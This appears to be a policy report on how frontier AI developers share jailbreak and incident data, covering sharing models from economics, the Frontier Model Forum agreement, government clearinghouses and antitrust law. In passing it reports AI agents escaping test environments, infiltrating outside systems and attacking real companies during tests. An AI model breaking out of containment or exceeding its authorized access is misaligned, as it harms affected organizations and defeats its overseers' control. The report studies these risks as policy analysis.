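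Which version fits AI developers depends on the jailbreak. The spared loss is the damage a scandal would do to the sharer, multiplied by how much the record reduces the scandal's probability. If a scandal at B would do A 300 units of damage, and A's record makes it one percentage point less likely, the spared loss is 3 units. A spared loss of that size seems plausible for a jailbreak that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, after which governments might restrict every developer. It is much less plausible for a jailbreak that merely embarrasses one company, or when the rival wouldn't act on the record. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 falls in between. It affected only Anthropic's product, and competitors could have gained customers from it. Yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google afterwards worked with Anthropic on a common scale for the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks.

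Developers' behaviour suggests that the original game fits most records. If sharing benefited a developer regardless of what its rivals did, developers would share without an agreement. The *FLARE-AI* survey suggests they rarely do. The Frontier Model Forum's members may share more among themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the Forum heavily for sharing and to publish how much they use it.

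### Members of unequal strength and size

Suppose A has strong safeguards and B has weak ones. A's record of a rare jailbreak is still worth 5 to B, but B's record is worth only 1 to A, which already blocks most of the attacks B sees. If both share and each loses 2 by doing so, B has a net gain of 3 and A has a net loss of 1. A will not share for the sake of B's data, however patient it is, because it would be better off without the pool. The gap FAR.AI measured between the best and worst defended models suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

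A may still want to share if it fears a scandal at B. It might also share in exchange for money, computing power or the time of B's testers. Requiring every member to contribute a minimum number of jailbreak records would not help much here, since A has little use for B's.

Differences in size also affect which companies share. Suppose that one shared record spares the industry 10 in expected losses from a scandal, and that these losses fall on companies in proportion to their revenue. A company with 60% of the revenue saves 6, which is more than the cost of 2, so it shares regardless of what the others do. A company with 10% saves only 1, so it withholds and benefits from the larger company's record. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the same logic for states, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and self-interest to provide a public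 good even if nobody else contributes. The data still gets shared in such a group, but the dominant members may set standards that mainly serve themselves.

### Two models of security sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest case, a dollar of shared spending protects the recipient as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each company would spend $10 alone, and each shares half of its knowledge, both can cut their spending by a third, to $6.67, and keep the same protection, because $6.67 plus half of the other's $6.67 is $10.

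In more general cases, sharing can raise or lower protection. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which sharing leads a company to cut its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, while its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses.

When the companies can choose how much to share, however, they share nothing, even though sharing has no direct cost in the model and neither company gains from a breach at the other. They hold back because when one company shares more, the other spends less on its own security and so has less knowledge to give back. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that the others suffer, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each has a reason to protect the whole group. Somebody would have to verify those losses, and nobody could quantify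 them for most jailbreaks.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result with a model that includes customers. In it, two competing companies choose their security spending and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing exposes a company to leaks that may drive its customers away, but it also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. Stronger demand leads the rival to raise its prices, which lets the sharer raise its own. This effect matters most when the products are close substitutes, so companies in more competitive industries share more. Larger companies also share more, because they gain on more sales.

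In this model, each company shares more when the other does, so sharing can spread. If one company commits before the other joins, both share more than they would if they chose at the same time. Companies still share less than would be best for society. A central body that coordinates their sharing can improve on this, provided it doesn't also help them fix prices, which antitrust law forbids.

If sharing doesn't increase demand for both companies' products, the companies in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share nothing, like those in Gordon and colleagues' model. That increase may not hold for a jailbreak pool, because customers can see that a developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but can't see what it contributes. Any gain in their trust therefore rewards joining more than sharing.

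Gal-Or and Ghose also found that companies have less reason to share knowledge that lowers a rival's cost on every sale, because the rival can use the savings to cut its prices. Some knowledge about running classifiers is of this kind. Developers pay for the computation classifiers use in each conversation, so a way to make them cheaper would be worth a lot to a competitor. Developers may therefore be more willing to share jailbreaks than the practical knowledge that would help a weaker rival block them.

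### What companies do in practice

Early evidence supported the view that companies would hold back. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Sharing was voluntary, and the centres offered no reward for full reporting. *From Cyber Risk Transfer to Resilience* (2026) still lists limited sharing of useful threat information as one obstacle to assessing cyber risk.

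Few studies have tested the theoretical models of information sharing. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017), a literature review, found that many theoretical studies assume sharing is beneficial, often without evidence from real companies. For *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues collected some evidence in late 2017 by surveying the 424 members of a Swiss centre where security managers from banks, power companies, government bodies and other operators of critical infrastructure exchange information. Of those members, 262 replied.

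Managers who expected others to return the favour shared more often and in more depth, as the repeated game predicts. Those who saw more obstacles to sharing shared less often and in less depth. The obstacles were mainly time and effort, so staff hours may matter more than their small role in the theory suggests. Managers who thought sharing would improve their reputation shared no more than others, but the questions concerned their reputation among fellow members, so the result provides little evidence about the customer trust in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

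The survey shows only a correlation between these attitudes and habits, because the managers described their own behaviour at a single point in time. Many of them also worked in different industries, so they could share information without helping a competitor. Mermoud and colleagues doubt that forcing companies to share would work better. Earlier attempts had disappointing results, perhaps because companies can respond by sending their competitors irrelevant or incomplete information.

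### Where the comparison with jailbreaks fails

In the model by Gordon and colleagues, a company that suffers a breach bears the loss itself, so it has a good reason to want its rivals' data. When someone jailbreaks an AI model to plan an attack, most of the harm falls on other people, and the developer suffers only through lawsuits, bad publicity or government action. The benefit of 5 in the game could therefore be much smaller for a developer than for a bank, even if the record is worth far more to the public. The cut in spending is also more worrying for AI, because if developers respond to a pool by testing less, they keep the savings while the public bears most of any added risk.

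A developer that shares a jailbreak is telling its competitors about a defect in its own main product, whereas an ISAC member is often reporting an attack on software it bought from someone else. The developer therefore risks more embarrassment and lost business than a bank that reports a flaw in its firewall.

Gal-Or and Ghose assume that when news of one company's breach gets out, some of its customers move to the other. Among AI developers, a leak of one company's jailbreak record can also harm its rival, because the jailbreak may work on both companies' models. Each member therefore has a direct interest in how carefully the others store the data, and a reason to hold back its most dangerous records if it doubts their security.

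AI developers have one advantage over the members of a large ISAC. Only a handful are at the frontier, so each can remember who has been helpful and expect to deal with the same companies again. But they are also racing one another. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead has little reason to care about next year's exchanges, and the weight it gives the future could fall below even 0.4.

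## What sharing arrangements exist among AI developers today?

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only known arrangement that lets leading developers share jailbreaks confidentially. The US government and several groups of companies have launched or proposed others, but most of these deal with ordinary software flaws or have not started yet.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its mandate was to establish secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety and risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page.

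All six companies signed the sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what the agreement would cover and to put legal protections in place, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. The Forum had also tried a more cautious kind of sharing, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published research on several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by this, since they had already made the material public.

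The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended operation. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A record might describe a group of attackers, their methods or the traces they leave.
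- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking into computers or acting without human control.

The Forum keeps the scope narrow because it wants to connect the technical teams that work on the most serious risks and give them information they can use. The agreement is therefore meant for jailbreaks that, for example, make a frontier model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The same technique would be of little interest if it only made a bakery's chatbot reveal a recipe.

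The agreement covers incidents without an attacker less clearly. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, nobody was trying to manipulate them, so the event was not a threat in the agreement's sense. It could count as evidence of a dangerous capability, or as a flaw in how the models were supposed to work. A member that wanted to share such an incident could probably find a category for it, but a member that didn't could argue that none applied. The Forum also plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

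Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, as the Forum sets out:

1. detecting threats and building profiles of attackers
2. making models safer during development, for instance by generating training data that addresses a known gap
3. planning how to respond to particular kinds of incident
4. evaluating models, including through red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers
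5. strengthening safeguards against known methods of attack
6. conducting safety research
7. writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
8. monitoring for misuse, unauthorized access and unusual behaviour
9. finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

Together these cover nearly everything a safety team does, and all of them exclude commercial uses. A member may train a classifier on a rival's jailbreak, but it may not use the record to plan a competing product. Safety and commercial uses are easy to separate for a jailbreak prompt but much harder to separate for a capability of concern. Suppose a developer tells the others that its unreleased model can now break into well-defended networks by itself. They need to know this to prepare, but they also learn how far ahead the developer is, which no rule can undo.

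The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no minimum contribution, so a member could apparently free ride for years.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum first reported results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared information from the three categories, including security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks. The repositories suggest that members exchange whole collections of attacks as well as warnings about single ones. The safety protocols may be at least as valuable as these collections to a poorly defended member.

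The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that could serve legitimate work or an attack. A question about how a virus spreads between people might come from a nurse or from someone planning to release one. If developers pool examples of such questions and agree on what a safe answer contains, an attacker has less to gain by switching to another company's model.

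In May 2026 the Forum reported that the sharing had produced concrete safety and security improvements across its member companies. It gave no examples. Its public accounts also leave out:

- how many records the members have exchanged
- how long after a discovery the others hear of it
- how much each company has contributed
- what happens to a member that breaks the rules
- whether anyone independent has checked the improvements

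These gaps make the claim hard to assess. A repository could hold ten jailbreaks or ten thousand, most of them could be new or a year out of date, and one company could have supplied nearly all of them. The claim is plausible, because even a modest exchange should help someone fix a problem, but it comes from an organization that the companies support. The Forum could publish some of the missing figures at little risk, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of jailbreaks shared last quarter or the typical delay.

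The events of July 2026 give limited evidence of how quickly developers warn one another. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so if the Forum's members had received an earlier private warning, it apparently hadn't prompted Anthropic to look. Other developers later disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The companies may have told one another before they told the public.

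### The plan to include other developers

In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion. On June 4 the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members, all of them party to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). As of September 10 the Forum's list of publications contained no announcement of a pilot or a new member, though a pilot could have started without one.

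SpaceXAI is the most conspicuous non-member. Its Grok 4.5 had by far the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's comparison of four models, so its users and the public might benefit more from SpaceXAI joining than from further sharing among the six current members.

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that building on relationships of trust is faster. His argument has considerable merit, since the Forum took about 20 months to get from its mandate to a signed agreement. However, he runs one of the existing channels, and his advice does little for developers excluded from all of them. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public.

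### Sharing data about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members were also using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a bakery could put 50,000 baking questions to a rival's chatbot, train its own chatbot on the answers, and get one nearly as good for a fraction of the cost. Many uses of distillation are legitimate, and developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation is adversarial when someone distils another company's model in breach of the terms of service.

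According to the story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, those three companies were taking part. OpenAI confirmed its role, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of model copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

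The companies have a clear commercial motive for this exchange. US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, and imitators can charge much less because they avoid most of the cost of research. Meserole defends the exchange on safety grounds, arguing that the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards. If the imitator releases the copy openly, anyone can run it with nothing to stop misuse. He also warns that foreign governments could use distilled models to attack American infrastructure.

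Both motives are real, but they do not always apply to the same copies. An openly released imitation that helps people write malicious software hurts the public and the companies. An imitation with strong safeguards that sells for half the price hurts only the companies and benefits customers. The same account data would help block either one, and the companies haven't said whether they treat the two differently. The agreement restricts members to safety and security uses, so an exchange that mainly kept cheap competitors out would fit poorly with its terms. Meserole said that legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

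The companies' willingness to cooperate on distillation is weak evidence that they will share jailbreaks freely. A company that reports an imitator harms a competitor that its rivals also face, and it does not have to admit a defect of its own, whereas a company that reports a jailbreak does.

### The planned government centre

The US government has planned an exchange on AI security since July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry such as banking or water. It would probably help AI companies tell one another and the government about threats, including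 vulnerabilities in AI models, so it might cover jailbreaks.

The centre had not opened when officials last gave a public update, in February 2026. Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American computer networks, said officials were still discussing a draft memo and he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies might already have, and hoped a well-designed centre would save the industry from having to create a parallel group later. In July, the latest story CyberScoop listed on the subject was still the one about his remarks. In the following months, companies proposed at least two groups of their own.

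A private organization in Florida uses the same name as the government's planned centre but is separate from it. It announced its opening in October 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*.

Developers can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems to CISA. In January 2025, the agency published a 33-page guide to sharing this information, which about 150 specialists from government and industry helped prepare. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes the guide's checklist, which asks for an account of the incident or vulnerability, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affects. The guide doesn't oblige competing developers to share information in return.

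### Gold Eagle

The government's newer scheme, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, is already running but has a different task. President Trump ordered the Treasury to form it in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, and the White House launched it on July 14. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and participation is voluntary, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

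Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models find in other software. The best models can now find these flaws faster than people can sort through them, and several organizations may report the same one. Gold Eagle takes in the reports, checks that each flaw is real and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then open a case on VINCE, the platform the agency already uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Government and industry engineers also help decide which flaws to fix first.

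If an AI model finds a flaw in the software that runs a bakery's till, Gold Eagle could help notify the till's manufacturer. It has no stated role when a customer tricks the bakery's chatbot with a crossword clue, because that weakness is in how the model responds to language. One incident can involve both kinds of problem, as when OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet while pursuing an impossible task. Gold Eagle would be suited to handling the flaw, which was in ordinary software that other organizations might use, but not the models' tendency to keep pursuing such a task.

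It is also unclear who participates in Gold Eagle. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that officials declined to name the companies and described them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. The national cyber director said that developers of open-source AI models were included but named none, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organizations decide which flaws to patch first.

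A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could borrow validation and duplicate removal from software vulnerability reporting, but fixes would be harder to organize. A software maker can usually write one patch for all its customers, whereas each AI developer has to adapt its own safeguards to a jailbreak.

### Proposals for sharing incidents

The most detailed proposal for sharing incident data is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft plan in August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 member organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

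Members would have to report when one of their AI systems entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorization. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that a company would have to report an incident even if its AI system believed the target was simulated. That rule would cover the cases in which Claude attacked real companies during a test.

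Under the draft, a member would notify affected organizations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. The member would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. It would also have to preserve evidence such as the prompts, the AI system's actions and the permissions it held. An Nvidia executive compared these logs to an aircraft's flight recorder.

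SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and advice. Members would have to report incidents by a deadline, which would go well beyond what the Forum has made public about its own agreement. But companies would get no formal legal protection for disclosing an incident, and the alliance can't compel anyone to join. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) pointed out the gaps in the alliance's membership at launch. If the leading developers stay away, SAFE will get most of its reports from companies that deploy AI systems and far fewer from those that train the most capable ones.

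Three of those developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, but its enforcement powers remain undecided, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Common standards would make records from different companies easier to compare, which would help a shared data pool even if the authority never held any data.

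On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The meetings bring SpaceXAI together with four of the Forum's members. The accord's four specific commitments concern each company's internal controls and outside assessments, and none requires the companies to exchange jailbreak or incident data.

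An older scheme, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, collects incidents from a wider range of organizations. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched it in October 2024. Organizations report attacks on AI systems and failures in them, and members of a trusted community receive the anonymized data. Anonymity makes contributing less embarrassing, but a frontier developer may still be easy to recognize because there are so few of them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, which may eventually let outside researchers send one report to several developers but was still a demonstration in July 2026.

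### Outside the United States

The UK, the EU and China seem to have no public counterpart to the Forum's agreement. European and British policy has focused on reporting to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. In October 2026, British ministers were considering compulsory safety reporting, according to the Financial Times article *UK ministers explore compulsory AI safety reporting*.

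Australia announced in November that it would legislate to make frontier developers notify the government rapidly of incidents. The announcement came with the findings of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated an Australian government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the review also recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A legal duty to notify can bring in companies that would never report voluntarily, but rival developers learn from the reports only if the government passes the lessons on.

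Chinese developers are the largest group that doesn't belong to any known sharing pool with the American companies. All six of the Forum's members are American, and the exchange on distillation treats some Chinese developers as adversaries, so they seem unlikely to be invited. Yet a jailbreak found in an American model may also work on a Chinese one, and it could harm people anywhere.

| Arrangement | Who is in | What they share | Who runs it | What it publishes |
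|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement (since March 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | The Forum | Brief progress updates and general guidance, without figures |
| FMF exchange on distillation (reported April 2026) | At least OpenAI, with Anthropic and Google also named in press reports | Signs that someone is copying a model | The Forum | No results |
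| CISA's voluntary channel (guide from January 2025) | Government agencies, AI companies, international partners | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | CISA | A guide to sharing |
| AI-ISAC (planned, no launch date as of February 2026) | AI companies, infrastructure operators, government | AI security threats, probably including flaws in models | Homeland Security would lead, with industry's role undecided | Nothing yet |
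| Gold Eagle (since July 2026) | Federal agencies, infrastructure companies and AI developers, mostly unnamed | Software flaws that AI models find | The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Flaws, through CISA's disclosure platform |
| SAFE (draft, August 2026) | Open to developers, deployers, cloud companies, researchers and others, with governments as observers | Incidents and certain near misses | An independent body, under the draft | Preliminary reports where appropriate, tests and advice |
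| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing (since October 2024) | Organizations that submit incidents and a trusted community of recipients | Anonymized accounts of incidents | MITRE | Mainly anonymized data for members |

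## What does the law allow developers to share?

American law probably allows AI developers to tell one another about most jailbreaks. However, no statute clearly covers this sharing, so a company's lawyers must reason from rules written for price-fixing and computer hacking. Lawyers who are unsure tend to advise against sharing. Whether sharing is legal also depends on what else a developer sends with the jailbreak, such as a customer's name or a hint about its next product.

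### Why antitrust law applies

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakeries tell each other next month's prices, each can raise its own knowing that the other won't undercut it, even if neither has promised anything. Courts therefore look closely at what competitors tell one another, even when they haven't signed a contract. If the bakeries only warn each other about a jailbreak that used a crossword to make their chatbots reveal recipes, they still compete as hard as before.

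Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. They would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to an exchange of jailbreaks. The exchange would probably pass, because it makes the products safer and leaves each developer free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge.

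An agreement to delay a release is much riskier. If two developers agree to hold back their next models until March, customers have less to choose from until then. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that such a deal could resemble a limit on output and so be illegal *per se*, even if the developers only wanted to keep new hacking abilities away from criminals. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. A developer can still delay its own model for as long as it likes if it decides alone.

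Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanges about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, but treats discussions of capabilities, training investment and release timing as a greater antitrust risk. Some safety information fits both categories. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities, for example, and a warning about one also reveals a developer's progress to its competitors.

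### What the antitrust agencies have told companies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. In October 2000, the department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to exchange information about cyberattacks, including attacks in progress. The department did not object as long as the participants limited their exchange to physical and computer security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products.

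The two agencies gave similar advice to all industries in a joint policy statement in April 2014. When it announced the statement, the Justice Department contrasted technical information about threats with prices, output and business plans, which competitors could use to coordinate. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) lists examples of technical data the agencies considered unobjectionable, such as malicious web addresses, computer code and alerts about an attack. A jailbreak prompt is much like these, because it describes a method of attack and would not help anyone set a price.

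A company that wants a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. The department issued one on cybersecurity sharing in October 2014, its first since the joint statement, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014). According to Just Security, these reviews often take months, which is too slow when a jailbreak is already spreading. But a pool could submit its standing rules for review once and then share whatever they allow, without requesting a letter for each jailbreak.

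Companies lost a more general source of advice in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The agencies argued that the guidelines did not account for AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal. The agencies advised companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead, which is less helpful to an engineer who must decide quickly whether to contact a rival. The withdrawal did not make any conduct illegal, and it did not cover the 2014 statement, although that statement had relied on the guidelines for its general approach.

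The agencies have since asked the public what a replacement should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading AI developer with a concern would get a meeting. The department was reportedly considering new guidance but seems not to have issued any by early December.

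Uncertainty about antitrust law has affected what developers discuss. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that members had needed a "fairly conservative approach" even to talk about how to identify distillation of their models. Just Security reports that he also said they had not discussed how to counter it. This is good evidence of caution, but distillation raises a harder antitrust question than jailbreaks do. Countering distillation together might mean agreeing to cut off the same customers, which can look like a boycott, whereas a developer that learns of a jailbreak can decide alone how to respond. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the antitrust risk, because citing it is more respectable than admitting that they are keeping quiet to avoid embarrassment.

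### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2014 statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015. The act shields companies from several kinds of lawsuit, including antitrust claims, when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or with the federal government. They must share for a cybersecurity purpose and follow the act's rules. The act doesn't protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans.

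The Act does not mention jailbreaks, but its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes information needed to describe a method of defeating a security control. Whether that covers a particular jailbreak may depend on what the jailbreak does, because the Act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the data in it. A customer who tricks a bakery's chatbot into revealing a confidential recipe has arguably defeated such a control. A person who gets instructions for a nerve agent may not have, because they may have stolen nothing from the developer, altered nothing and knocked nothing offline. The Act could therefore protect a warning about the first jailbreak more clearly than a warning about the second, which is more dangerous.

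The Act is more likely to protect sharing a jailbreak that was used for hacking. If someone uses one to get a model to help break into a hospital's computers, the prompt is part of an attack on an information system, and sharing it could help other developers prevent similar attacks. The record should still explain how the jailbreak is connected to the attack, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer product's terms of service.

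Experts disagree about how much the Act's definitions cover. Just Security concludes that the Act doesn't cover the current risks from AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, though he wants Congress to update them. The two views are compatible in practice, because an argument that may win a lawsuit still doesn't give a cautious company the certainty it wants before sharing data.

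The Act may also be about to expire. It originally ran until September 30, 2025, lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and lapsed again early in 2026. Congress has since renewed it through temporary funding bills, and it now expires on December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but that definition would not by itself make a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator. Thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders in November to support the ten-year extension.

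Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Renewing the Act through the defence bill would bypass his committee, but that bill has its own problems, including a dispute over funding for the war with Iran. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that on December 3 the Senate's majority leader began the process for a package that may combine the defence bill with government funding, and that he expected to release the text that weekend at the earliest. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes White House preparations for another temporary funding bill, lasting until March 31. Like earlier ones, it would probably renew the Act, but only for a few months. As of December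 5, Congress had passed neither the package nor the temporary bill.

Sharing would not become illegal if the Act lapsed, but companies would lose its protection for anything they shared while it was not in force. Daniel said he hadn't seen sharing change much without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. That matters for AI because most developers don't yet belong to a pool. Industry groups quoted by Federal News Network say that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, also relies on the Act's protections.

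### The bill to protect AI security sharing

In July 2026, two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption written for AI. Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help one another with six kinds of risk:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organization one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
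2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with a significant effect on security or public health and safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the outcomes above.
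6. Somebody could gain unauthorized access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of those outcomes or acting for one of the four countries.

This list would settle many of the doubts about the 2015 Act. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons fits the second category even if it harms no computer. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems would probably fit the fourth. A jailbreak that only produces convincing scam emails might fit none of them. A pool that relied on the exemption would therefore have to sort its records first.

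A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill lets only an insubstantial part of the conduct serve other purposes. This test would be easy to meet for most jailbreaks but harder for data about distillation, because stopping imitators also protects developers' profits. A company that receives information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. For example, it might keep shared jailbreaks on a system that its product managers can't access.

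The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Before acting on such an agreement, the companies would have to send a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department would have to withhold the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why competing models were delayed.

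The Justice Department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence. It could also do so when the companies had acted in good faith, if it showed that their conduct would probably increase the covered risks overall. Private parties could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

The bill's protection is narrower than the 2015 Act's because it covers only antitrust claims, so it wouldn't help a company that a user sued over privacy. The bill's exclusions are looser, though. They cover price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but not exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans, which the Act also excludes. The exclusive-purpose test might exclude those anyway, but adding them to the bill would be simple.

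Representative Bob Latta, one of the bill's sponsors in the House, had tried to attach a similar exemption to the defence bill in June with his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The July bill has not become law.

### Do developers need an exemption?

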